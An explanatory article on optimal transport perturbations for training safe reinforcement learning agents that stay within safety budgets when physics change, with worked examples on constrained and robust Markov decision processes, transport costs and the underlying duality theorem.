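# Optimal transport perturbations for training safe reinforcement learning agents

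## Safe reinforcement learning when the environment changes

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Researchers usually train the agent in one environment, often a simulator, and an agent that respects the limit there can break it when the physics differ slightly, because a joint has worn or a load is heavier than planned. Optimal transport perturbations (OTP) are a training technique for this problem. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, let the agent gather its data in a single, undisturbed environment. Before the agent learns from a step, the algorithm replaces the recorded next state with a somewhat worse one, within a fixed allowance.

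### A cart, a pole and the basic terms

In one of the simulated tasks Queeney and colleagues use, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to swing up a pole hinged to the cart and keep it upright. Each episode, or attempt, lasts 1,000 steps. The pole has length 1.00 during training, and the tests use poles from 0.75 to 1.25. The simulator that supplies all the training data is the *nominal environment*. A simulator with altered physics, here another pole length, is a *test environment*.

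The *state* describes the situation at one step, here the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. An *action* is a choice available to the agent at that step, here a push on the cart. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, which assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The *transition model* is the probability distribution of the next state given the current state and action, and it depends on the physics of the system. The same push on the same cart moves a long pole differently from a short one, so changing the pole's length changes the transition model but not the possible states and actions.

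Each step of the cart task brings a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds these rewards into a *discounted return*, multiplying each one by a *discount factor* once for every step of delay. With the factor of 0.99 that Queeney and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected discounted return from a given state, and the *Q function* gives the expected discounted return from taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterward. These functions express a trade-off that Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers the main difficulty of such problems. An action may bring a high immediate reward but lead to a state from which little further reward can be obtained.

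The agent has to estimate its Q function. It does this using a *Bellman target*, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value. Suppose a push earns 0.9 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 80. The target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1, and the algorithm moves its estimate for that state and push a little towards 80.1. It learns from past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), which it stores in a *replay buffer* and can reuse many times.

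### A budget for unsafe steps

Safety enters as a second signal beside the reward. In the cart task this *safety cost* is 1 at any step where the cart is outside a permitted stretch of track and 0 at any other. A *constrained Markov decision process* is the problem of earning as much reward as possible while the expected total safety cost stays within a *safety budget* B:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B$$

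Here π is the policy, p the transition model, γ the discount factor, r the reward and c the safety cost. The expectation is over the randomness in an episode.

Queeney and colleagues set the limit at B = 100 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy that leaves the permitted stretch on 10% of steps counts as safe. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that has no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 200 in each of the others also counts as safe. This definition of safety is sensible for wear on a joint or time spent in a zone that one would rather avoid, but it is a poor one for collisions with people.

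The formula discounts the safety cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of unsafe steps adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no policy could exceed a discounted budget of 100. The budget restricts a policy only if it is a plain count of unsafe steps per episode, which is how the 10% above was calculated. Queeney and colleagues do not explain how to convert between the discounted cost and this count.

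### Why a policy that meets the budget can break it

An agent that maximises reward under a limit on expected safety cost tends to go right up to the limit. Suppose the limit is an average of 100 unsafe steps per episode, a careful policy averages 80, and a bolder one earns more reward but averages 180. An agent that randomly chose the bold policy with a probability of one in five before each episode would average 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 180 = 100 unsafe steps, exactly the limit, and its expected reward would be higher than that of the careful policy alone. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if some policy that breaks the limit would earn more than the best policy within it, the optimal policy has an expected safety cost equal to the limit. The proof needs a slightly enlarged class of policies,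 and the equality holds on average, not in each episode. A trained neural network is never exactly optimal, so some slack may remain in practice, but the training objective doesn't reward keeping it.

If a longer pole makes the cart travel a little further on each swing, and the average rises from 100 unsafe steps to 104, the policy is no longer safe, even though it chooses actions exactly as before. The effect can also be much larger than the change in physics, because each step starts where the last one ended, so a small deviation affects every later step. Grand-Clément notes that, for models estimated from data, a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and it is unclear whether a policy that performs well under the estimated probabilities would also perform well under similar ones.

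Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained an ordinary safe agent on ten simulated tasks until it met its limit on average, froze the policy, and then gradually changed the physics. On the cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, the agent exceeded its limit by more and earned less reward as the simulator moved away from the training setting. In a wider comparison over six tasks, such agents exceeded their limits by an average of 0.18 per step in environments they had not met in training. For comparison, the limit in the paper's example cart task was 0.115 per step.

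Changed dynamics and corrupted observations can both make a safe policy unsafe, but they are different problems. Liu and colleagues study corrupted observations, where a faulty sensor or an attacker misreports the angle of the pole. The agent then chooses a push for the wrong angle, but the cart and pole still move from their true state under the usual physics. When the dynamics change, the agent observes the state correctly, but its push has a different result. OTP is easy to confuse with corrupted observations because it also shifts states. However, it shifts the *next* state in a recorded transition, to represent physics that would have led somewhere else, and the agent still observes its current state accurately.

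### Training for the worst transition model

A remedy is to ask for safety under many transition models at once. The collection of models that the policy should withstand is the *uncertainty set*, written 𝒫, and the *robust constrained* Markov decision process replaces both averages in the earlier problem by their worst cases over this set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B$$

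Here, inf gives the lowest reward under any model in 𝒫, and sup gives the highest safety cost. A policy that satisfies the constraint stays within budget under every model in 𝒫, and the solution is the one with the highest worst-case reward among these policies. These guarantees don't extend to models outside 𝒫. Mankowitz and colleagues, who gave an early definition of the problem, also defined a milder version that uses the worst case for the safety cost but the nominal environment for the reward. They recommend it when altered physics are likely to hurt safety much more than performance.

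Solving the problem requires one more assumption, *rectangularity*. Under this assumption, each state-action pair has its own set of possible next-state distributions, and the uncertainty set contains every combination formed by choosing one distribution from each. The worst case for one state-action pair therefore does not restrict the worst case for another.

The rectangularity assumption is odd in the cart example because a real pole has one length, which governs every transition in the episode. A rectangular set that contains the transition models for all lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 also contains a model in which the pole behaves like a short one when it leans left and like a long one when it leans right. No such pole exists, but a robust policy must still be safe with it, so the assumption adds more caution than the physical problem requires. Worst-case training can be too cautious. On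 a walker with altered thigh lengths, Mankowitz and colleagues found that their robust agents stayed far below the permitted safety cost, which they took as a sign that the solution may be too conservative.

The reason to accept the rectangularity assumption is computational. Grand-Clément gives a small example in which a single unknown probability governs the transitions out of two states. The worst value of that probability is 1 for one state and 0 for the other. It cannot be both, so the worst case cannot be found by looking at one state at a time. He also shows that, for general uncertainty sets, computing even a single fixed policy's worst-case performance can be NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows, and that the best policy may depend on the whole history of the episode. Rectangularity splits the search into a small problem at each state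 and action, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains.

Mankowitz and colleagues describe the worst case as an opponent, "nature", who may choose a new transition model at every step. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that one unchanging choice for each state and action already attains this worst case if the policy depends only on the current state. For such a policy, the opponent is therefore no harsher a test than a fixed but unknown environment.

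### Two Bellman targets, two worst cases

With the search broken up in this way, the worst case fits into the Bellman target. For reward and for safety cost respectively, the robust versions are

$$y_r=r+\gamma\,\inf_{q\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V_r(s')\big]$$

$$y_c=c+\gamma\,\sup_{q\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V_c(s')\big]$$

where r and c are the reward and the safety cost of the step, M is the menu for the current state and action, q is one next-state distribution from that menu, s′ is a next state drawn from q, and the two V's are the values of the next state for reward and for safety cost. The results, y with the subscript r or c, are the *robust Bellman targets*, and the rules that turn an old Q function into a new one are the *robust Bellman operators*. Each application of such an operator shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate Q functions by at least the discount factor.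 Repeated application therefore leads to a single answer from any starting point, and the usual learning methods carry over. The rest of a safe learning algorithm can stay as it is, with robust Q functions in place of the ordinary ones.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the operators apply to the earlier push, which earned a reward of 0.9 and had no safety cost. The menu has only three entries to keep the example small.

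| Pole length | Value of next state, reward | Value of next state, safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 78 | 12 |
| 1.00 (nominal) | 80 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 76 | 9 |

The ordinary targets use the middle row and are 80.1 for reward and 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 for safety cost. The robust target for reward uses the long pole and is 0.9 + 0.99 × 76 = 76.14, while the robust target for safety cost uses the short pole and is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each update therefore accounts for both a long pole and a short pole. The definition doesn't require a single environment that is bad for both reward and safety cost, and often none exists.

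In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) build a two-state problem in which the main reward and the constraint have different worst cases. The agent earns its main reward in one state. The constraint requires a second reward to reach a threshold, and the agent earns that reward by visiting the other state. One action leaves the agent where it is with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the main reward is 0.25, because the agent then leaves the rewarding state most often, while the worst case for the constraint is 0.75.

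The split affects the algorithms. A common way to solve a constrained problem is to penalize each unit of violation and adjust the penalty until the constraint holds. Under mild conditions, the penalized version of an ordinary constrained problem has the same optimal value as the original. Ma and colleagues show that the two values can differ in the robust problem. Their numerical illustration does not work, because it sets the threshold at 1, which no policy in the example can reach. With an attainable threshold of 0.1, their formulas give 1.755 for the penalized problem and 1.727 for the original, so the gap exists but is small in this example.

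The remaining problem is to find the worst case in practice, where states are continuous and the agent sees only one outcome per step. Two established methods handle changed dynamics by changing how the agent collects data. Domain randomization trains the agent in many randomly drawn simulator settings, such as a different pole length for each episode, which requires a simulator with adjustable physics. Adversarial training uses an adversarial program to push the cart or override the agent's actions during data collection. Using it means accepting this interference and any unsafe steps it causes.

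Queeney and colleagues object that a team without an accurate simulator has to train on the real machine, where it can't freely change the physics and wouldn't want an adversary interfering. OTP doesn't change how data is collected. It considers the worst case only when computing the two robust targets, searching among transition models whose optimal transport cost from the nominal model is small.

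## Measuring how far a changed environment lies from the training one

The robust Bellman targets need a set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action. OTP includes every distribution close enough to the nominal one, and it measures closeness with optimal transport. The optimal transport distance between two distributions is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where work depends on how much probability moves and how far.

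### Couplings and transport costs

A cart stands 1.00 metres along its track and receives a push. In the nominal environment, the cart moves to 1.10 metres if its wheels grip, with probability 0.8, and stays at 1.00 if they slip, with probability 0.2. In a changed environment, the cart moves to 1.12 metres if its wheels grip, but they slip with probability 0.3. The table shows one way to turn the nominal distribution into the changed one.

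| Nominal next state | Probability moved to 1.00 | Probability moved to 1.12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

A table of this kind is a *coupling*, a joint probability distribution over pairs of next states whose row totals match the nominal distribution and whose column totals match the changed one. A coupling may split the probability at one point between several destinations, as in the row for 1.10.

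The *transport cost function* d(ŝ′, s′) is the price of moving one unit of probability from the nominal next state ŝ′ to another next state s′. Queeney and colleagues require only that the price is never negative, that staying put is free, and that the function meets a mild continuity condition. If the price is the absolute distance, the coupling in the table costs 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.024. Pairing the nominal and changed outcomes independently would cost 0.052. The *optimal transport cost* is the lowest cost that any coupling can achieve, which is 0.024 in this example:

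$$\mathrm{OTC}_d(\hat p,q)=\inf_{\nu\in\Gamma(\hat p,q)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat s',s')\sim\nu}\big[d(\hat s',s')\big]$$

Here p̂ is the nominal next-state distribution, q is the other distribution, and Γ(p̂, q) is the set of all couplings between them.

If the cost of moving a unit of probability is the distance raised to a power k of at least 1 (most papers write p for this power), the k-th root of the optimal transport cost is the *Wasserstein distance*. With k = 1, the distance in the example is 0.024. With k = 2, the average squared distance is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.0004 = 0.00128, and its square root is about 0.036. A higher power gives more weight to long moves, even rare ones. The extra slipping, which moves a tenth of the probability by 10 centimetres, makes up 42% of the optimal transport cost for k = 1 and 78% for k = 2.

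Another choice is a cost of 1 for every move, whatever its length. The optimal transport cost is then the *total variation distance*, the share of the probability that has to move. It is 0.8 in the example, and would still be 0.8 if a good push took the cart to 5.00 instead of 1.12.

The menu M for a state and action contains every next-state distribution within a *radius* ε of the nominal one:

$$M=\{\,q:\ \mathrm{OTC}_d(\hat p,q)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

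Together, these sets of allowed distributions make up the uncertainty set. In *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) describe how the radius and the transport cost shape such sets. A radius near zero leaves only the nominal distribution, while on a bounded state space a large enough radius admits every distribution. Raising the transport cost shrinks the set.

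### Why this measure suits changes in physics

Changing the physics usually shifts an outcome slightly. If the wheels never slip, the push takes the cart from 1.00 to exactly 1.10 in the nominal environment and to exactly 1.12 in the changed one. The table compares three measures on this gap, a much smaller gap, and a much larger gap.

| Changed next state | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Total variation | Transport cost (absolute distance) |
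|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1001 | infinite | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1.12 | infinite | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5.00 | infinite | 1 | 3.90 |

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a common measure in machine learning, averages the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It is infinite here because the nominal distribution assigns the changed outcome a probability of zero. Total variation is 1 because all the probability has to move. Of the three measures, only the transport cost distinguishes a change of a tenth of a millimetre from one of almost four metres.

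If the nominal next state is certain, a Kullback-Leibler set of any finite radius contains only the nominal distribution, and robust training becomes ordinary training. All five tasks that Queeney and colleagues use have deterministic dynamics, so a Kullback-Leibler set around the exact simulator would have no effect on any of them. A total variation set with a radius of 0.1 does contain other distributions, but they are unsuitable because each leaves at least 90% of the probability at 1.10 and may put the rest anywhere, including the far end of the track. The set excludes the small shift in which the cart always lands at 1.1001.

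Adding noise to the model makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite, but its value then depends on how much noise is added. If both next states have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence between the distributions centred on 1.10 and 1.12 is 2. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the divergence is 200. The transport cost is 0.02 in both cases.

Probability ratios are more suitable when there is no meaningful distance between outcomes, for example when a machine either works or fails and only the failure rate is uncertain. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that optimal transport mostly adds overhead when its cost function reflects nothing relevant to the task.

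### The percentage-based cost in OTP

For their experiments Queeney and colleagues chose a price based on percentages. For a state s with n coordinates, it is

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\hat\Delta_i}-1\right)^2$$

Here Δ̂ᵢ is the nominal change in coordinate i, from the current state to the nominal next state, and Δᵢ is the actual change, from the current state to the other next state. In the cart example, the nominal change is 0.10 and the actual change is 0.12. The ratio of actual to nominal is 1.2, so the formula gives a distance of (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

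Queeney and colleagues set the typical size of a shift to 2%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.02² = 0.0004. If the cart's position is the only coordinate and the next state is certain, this radius allows next states from 1.098 to 1.102. The changed environment, whose next state is 1.12, lies far outside this range because its 20% shift corresponds to 0.2² = 0.04, a hundred times the radius.

This measure has a simple physical meaning in some cases. When a constant force pushes a cart from rest without friction, the distance and speed the cart gains in one step are inversely proportional to its mass. A 2% limit then covers carts about 2% lighter or heavier.

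The limit of 1.102 applies only when the next state is certain, because the radius ε limits the *average* transport cost. A distribution that puts 99% of the probability at 1.10 and 1% at 1.12 has an average cost of 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, so it belongs to the set. The set also includes a distribution in which the cart travels twice as far as usual, to 1.20, once in 2,500 pushes. More generally, the total probability of next states with a transport cost of at least C is at most ε/C.

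Aolaritei and colleagues see including rare, large deviations as an advantage because it protects against extreme events while limiting how likely they can be. They cite experiments in electricity trading as support. Including such deviations is less natural when a pole has the wrong length, since that changes every swing a little and doesn't throw the cart off course once in a hundred pushes. The set therefore contains some models that no pole length would produce, and the rectangularity assumption adds others. A limit on the longest move would remove these rare jumps, and the Wasserstein distance approaches such a limit as the power k grows.

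The percentage-based cost depends on the direction of the move, so it isn't a distance, and the resulting optimal transport cost isn't a Wasserstein distance. For example, starting from the state 1.00, moving the next state from 1.10 to 1.12 has a cost of 0.04, but moving it from 1.12 to 1.10 has a cost of about 0.028. This asymmetry isn't a problem in OTP because it always measures from the nominal model outwards.

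### Coordinates that do not move

If a coordinate doesn't change in the nominal transition, the denominator in the formula is zero. Queeney and colleagues define 0/0 as 1, so the transport cost is zero if the coordinate stays where it is and infinite if it moves. A joint at rest in the nominal transition must therefore stay at rest under every model in the set, whatever the radius. The set excludes disturbances such as a gust of wind or a knock that sets the joint moving.

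Changes of exactly zero are probably rare in a walking robot, because gravity and contact with the ground keep most coordinates moving. Small changes are common, though, because a joint slows down each time it reverses direction, and the percentage-based transport cost restricts these almost as tightly. The next table compares this cost with an additive one, the squared difference between the two next states. It assumes a single coordinate, a deterministic next state and a radius of 0.0004.

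| Nominal change in the coordinate | Largest shift, percentage-based price | Largest shift, additive price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The additive distance allows the same shift everywhere, so it permits both a next state of 1.12 for the cart and a movement of 0.02 in a resting joint. It is better suited to a new force that acts regardless of how the system is moving, while the percentage-based distance is better suited to changes that strengthen or weaken existing motion, such as a different mass.

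Aolaritei and colleagues point out that a high transport cost can be used to keep probability out of chosen regions. This is useful for excluding physically impossible next states, but a push on a resting joint is physically possible. Queeney and colleagues present OTP as a method for general disturbances. Their definition of the uncertainty set supports this claim because it allows many transport cost functions, but the one used in their experiments covers a narrower class of disturbances.

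### Units and states with many coordinates

The additive transport cost also has a weakness, because it depends on the units. The cart's state mixes metres and radians. Recording the position in centimetres instead of metres turns a shift of 0.02 into a shift of 2, which raises the squared cost from 0.0004 to 4. Zhu and colleagues advise normalising coordinates with different units so that none of them dominates the cost. Using percentage changes does this automatically because the units cancel.

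One compromise would be to divide each shift by the typical change in that coordinate over the recorded data. The units would still cancel, and a resting joint could move. The definition of the uncertainty set allows this scaling, but the neural networks in OTP would also have to change, because they express each shift as a percentage of the recorded change and so can't move a resting coordinate either.

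The limit on a single coordinate also depends on the number of coordinates, because the percentage-based measure averages over them. With two coordinates, one may shift by about 2.8% if the other keeps its nominal change, since half of 0.028² is about 0.0004. With 25, one may shift by 10% if the others keep theirs. In general, the limit for one coordinate is 2% times the square root of n, the number of coordinates, so a fixed radius allows a larger disturbance to a single joint on a robot with more joints. In practice, Queeney and colleagues also cap each coordinate's shift at 4%, which is the tighter limit for any state with more than four coordinates. They apply the radius only to the average of the measure over many recorded transitions.

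Averaging also treats the coordinates as unrelated. A joint's angle and rotation speed normally change together, but the averaged distance allows one to change without the other. The problem is worse for camera images. Turning the camera slightly changes thousands of pixels, while the disappearance of a small obstacle changes only a few, so a pixel-based distance would treat the harmless turn as the larger change.

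For images, researchers therefore usually measure shifts using features that a neural network has learned, according to Zhu and colleagues. They caution that poorly chosen features can distort distances and harm performance, and that estimates of Wasserstein distances from samples can converge slowly in high dimensions. Slow convergence matters less for OTP, which measures the size of each shift directly and doesn't estimate the distance between two sets of samples.

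For simple control tasks, Zhu and colleagues consider straight-line distance a possible transport cost. When knowledge of the task is available, they prefer costs that use it, such as distances based on how a robot's joints move or how close the system is to an unsafe state. The percentage-based cost solves the problem of units but ignores the task. A 2% change in the cart's motion has the same transport cost in the middle of the permitted stretch as at the edge, where it could cause an unsafe step. Queeney and colleagues list the need to choose a transport cost function and a radius among their method's limitations.

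### From moving earth to robust control

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the optimal transport problem in 1781 for moving soil to build fortifications, with each load going to a single destination. In work on economic planning published in 1939, Leonid Kantorovich studied the version that uses couplings, which allow a load to be split. The Wasserstein distance is named after Leonid Vaseršteĭn, who used it in a 1969 paper on large systems of automata.

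The use of optimal transport in robust decision-making grew out of two lines of research. One is robust Markov decision processes, which Grand-Clément describes as an active area since the mid-2000s. The other is distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision with the best result under the worst distribution near the observed data. Aolaritei and colleagues report that researchers first used sets of distributions defined by optimal transport mainly in distributionally robust optimisation, where the resulting problems often remain solvable, and later applied them to control and to estimating hidden states.

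In control problems, uncertainty about the present passes through the dynamics and affects every later state. Aolaritei and colleagues place optimal transport sets around the starting state and the noise of a linear system, and show that another optimal transport set can describe the resulting uncertainty about the state at any later time. A robust Markov decision process instead places the sets around the next-state distributions and applies the worst case at every step.

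Yang introduced Wasserstein sets to decision processes of this kind in 2017. According to Zhu and colleagues, finding the worst case was difficult because it requires searching over infinitely many distributions. Yang used a duality result by Kantorovich to turn this search into a convex optimisation problem of finite size, provided that the nominal distribution has finitely many outcomes. In 2021 Clement and Kroer developed methods intended for larger problems.

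Several groups had used Wasserstein sets in robust reinforcement learning before OTP. Queeney and colleagues extended the approach to transport cost functions that aren't based on a distance, and applied it to the safety cost as well as the reward.

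## Why a worst-case environment can be replaced by a shifted next state

For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains infinitely many next-state distributions, and the robust Bellman target depends on the worst of them. A recorded transition supplies only one next state, drawn from the nominal distribution. Queeney and colleagues' main theorem is that, under two assumptions, the algorithm can compute the robust target by moving each recorded next state to a worse one, without constructing another distribution. The theorem builds on a duality result from applied probability. The theorem has a gap that affects simulators without randomness, including those in the OTP experiments.

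### Replacing the limit with a price

Take the safety cost, for which the worst case is the highest expected value. (For the reward, the signs change and the argument stays the same.) With V for the safety value of the next state, p̂ for the nominal next-state distribution and ε for the radius, the worst case is

$$W(\varepsilon)=\sup_{q:\ \mathrm{OTC}_d(\hat p,q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V(s')\big]$$

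A distribution q is in this set exactly when some coupling turns p̂ into q at an average transport cost of at most ε. A coupling specifies where the probability at each nominal next state ŝ′ goes, so choosing a distribution from the set amounts to choosing these destinations within the cost limit.

Now suppose that each unit of transport cost has a price λ, which is zero or positive. A coupling within the limit leaves an unused amount ε − E[d], which can't be negative. Adding λ times this amount to the expected value therefore can't lower it:

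$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')-\lambda\,d(\hat s',s')\big]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\Big[\sup_{s'}\big\{V(s')-\lambda\,d(\hat s',s')\big\}\Big]$$

The second inequality follows from moving each nominal next state to the destination with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for the move. The last expression doesn't depend on the coupling, so for each λ it is an upper bound on the expected safety value under every distribution in the set.

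Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case:

$$W(\varepsilon)=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\Big[\sup_{s'}\big\{V(s')-\lambda\,d(\hat s',s')\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

This equality is an instance of *strong duality*. The right-hand side, the *dual problem*, is a search over one number instead of over infinitely many distributions. Its only expectation is over the nominal distribution, so samples from the nominal environment are enough to estimate it.

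The theorem requires the transport cost to meet the conditions that OTP also sets, and to be zero only when the state stays put. The value function must be upper semicontinuous, taking the higher value at a jump, and must have a finite expectation under the nominal distribution. The state space can be any Euclidean space, and Blanchet and Murthy also cover far more general spaces, such as spaces of random paths.

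A few days after that paper appeared, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) presented an independent proof of a very similar result. It covers transport costs that are powers of a distance, but OTP needs the earlier, more general result because its percentage-based cost isn't a distance.

Even the general version doesn't quite match the definitions in OTP. OTP also allows costs that are zero for small moves, and its percentage-based cost is infinite when a perturbation moves a coordinate that the nominal transition leaves unchanged, while the theorem assumes finite costs. Neither mismatch looks serious. The proof relies mainly on the fact that leaving the next state unchanged has zero cost, and for a given nominal next state, one can exclude the states with infinite cost from the start.

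### The price in numbers

Suppose the next state is certain and the safety value rises by 2 for each unit of movement in one direction. The transport cost is the squared distance, and the radius is 0.04. With a multiplier of λ on the transport cost, a shift of x adds 2x to the safety value and incurs a penalty of λx². The net gain is largest at x = 1/λ, where it equals 1/λ. The upper bound on the rise in safety value is therefore 1/λ + 0.04λ.

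| Price λ | Best shift | Transport cost of the shift | Rise in safety value | Upper bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With a multiplier of 2.5, the best shift has four times the transport cost that the radius permits, and with a multiplier of 10 it has only a quarter. With a multiplier of 5, the transport cost equals the radius and the rise equals its upper bound, so no distribution in the set can produce a larger rise than a shift of 0.2.

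If the nominal safety value is 8, as in the earlier push example, the worst case is 8.4. The target for the safety cost rises from 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 to 0.99 × 8.4 = 8.316.

The optimal Lagrange multiplier also measures how sensitive the worst case is to the radius. Here the rise is 2√ε, so increasing the radius from 0.04 to 0.05 takes it from 0.400 to 0.447. This increase of 0.047 is close to the 0.05 obtained by multiplying the extra 0.01 by the multiplier of 5. If the radius is large enough for all the probability to reach the highest value, the optimal multiplier is zero because a larger radius would not raise the worst case further.

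### The theorem behind OTP

In the example, the worst distribution comes from moving the nominal next state by a fixed amount. The theorem extends this to nominal distributions with many possible next states. It considers functions g that assign a destination to each nominal next state. For the safety cost, it states that the robust target is

$$y_c=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\big[V_c\big(g_c(\hat s')\big)\big]$$

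where the function g_c solves

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\big[V_c(g(\hat s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\big[d(\hat s',g(\hat s'))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The reward target has the same form, with a second function g_r that minimises the reward value under the same constraint. The two functions can shift the same next state in different directions, just as the two robust targets can have different worst cases.

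This form suits learning from recorded data because each next state in the replay buffer is already a sample from p̂. The algorithm applies g_c to that state and uses the value of the shifted state in the Bellman target. Averaged over many samples, these targets give the expectation in the theorem. Replacing the recorded next state with the shifted one produces a *virtual transition*, which the agent never experiences. Queeney and colleagues approximate g_c and g_r with neural networks.

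The first of the two assumptions is that the value function for safety cost is upper semicontinuous, the value function for reward is lower semicontinuous (it takes the lower value at a jump), and both have finite expectations under the nominal distribution. Neural networks with the usual building blocks satisfy the continuity condition. The values are bounded, and so have finite expectations, if the rewards and safety costs are bounded, as they are in all the OTP tasks.

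The second assumption is that an optimal coupling exists, so that some distribution attains the worst case. Gao and Kleywegt give an example where no distribution does. Suppose the next state is 0 with certainty, the value is zero up to state 1 and then rises by 1 per unit, the transport cost is the absolute distance, and the radius is 0.5. Moving 10% of the probability to state 5 gives an expected value of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Moving 1% to state 50 gives 0.49, and moving 0.1% to state 500 gives 0.499. Moving less probability farther brings the expected value arbitrarily close to 0.5, but it never reaches 0.5. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) contains another such example, also with a nominal distribution concentrated at zero.

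A bounded value function doesn't guarantee that an optimal coupling exists. Blanchet and Murthy give an example in which the value climbs towards 1 without reaching it, and the transport cost never exceeds 1 however long the move. A radius of 2 then permits any move, and a longer move is always slightly worse, so no move is the worst. An optimal coupling does exist if the state space is closed and bounded. Queeney and colleagues suggest limiting the permitted next states to such a region, which is a mild restriction for a robot whose joints have limited angles and speeds. On an unbounded space, an optimal coupling still exists if the transport cost grows without limit, the value grows more slowly than the cost, and the optimal multiplier on the transport constraint is positive.

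The proof compares the search for the worst distribution with the search for the worst function. Strong duality gives the answer to the first search. For the second, one can again replace the limit on transport with a penalty. A function can map each nominal next state separately, so for a given penalty weight the optimal choice is to send each one to the destination with the highest value after subtracting the transport penalty. This is the same calculation as in the dual problem above, so the two searches have the same dual.

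To show that some function attains this common value, Queeney and colleagues take the optimal multiplier λ\* and let g\*(ŝ′) be a next state that is optimal for that multiplier. They then use *complementary slackness*, the condition that if λ\* is positive, the average transport cost equals the radius. The terms with λ\* cancel, so the expected value under g\* equals the worst case. The argument works in the example with slope 2, where g\* is the shift of 0.2.

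### One limit shared by several next states

The constraint on g limits the average transport cost, so some next states can move further than the radius would otherwise allow if others move less. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and the safety value has a slope of 1 near one and 3 near the other. The transport cost is again the squared distance, with a radius of 0.04.

| Limit on transport cost | Shift where the slope is 1 | Shift where the slope is 3 | Rise in expected safety value |
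|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 on average | 0.089 | 0.268 | 0.447 |
| 0.04 for each next state | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

The penalty per unit of transport cost is about 5.59 for both next states, and the best shift is the slope divided by twice this penalty. The next state with slope 3 therefore shifts three times as far as the other and accounts for 90% of the transport cost. Limiting the average transport cost concentrates transport where it raises the safety value most, so the worst case is 12% higher than with a separate limit for each next state.

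Suppose the value is linear near each outcome and the distance is squared. With an average limit, the average value can rise by the square root of the radius times the root mean square of the slopes. With separate limits, it can rise by the square root of the radius times the ordinary mean of the slopes. The two rises are equal when all slopes are the same, and they differ more when danger is concentrated in rare outcomes. For example, suppose the radius is 0.04 and the value is flat near 99% of the outcomes but has a slope of 10 near the remaining 1%. The average limit then permits a shift of 2 in the rare case and a rise of 0.2, while separate limits permit a shift of 0.2 and a rise of 0.02.

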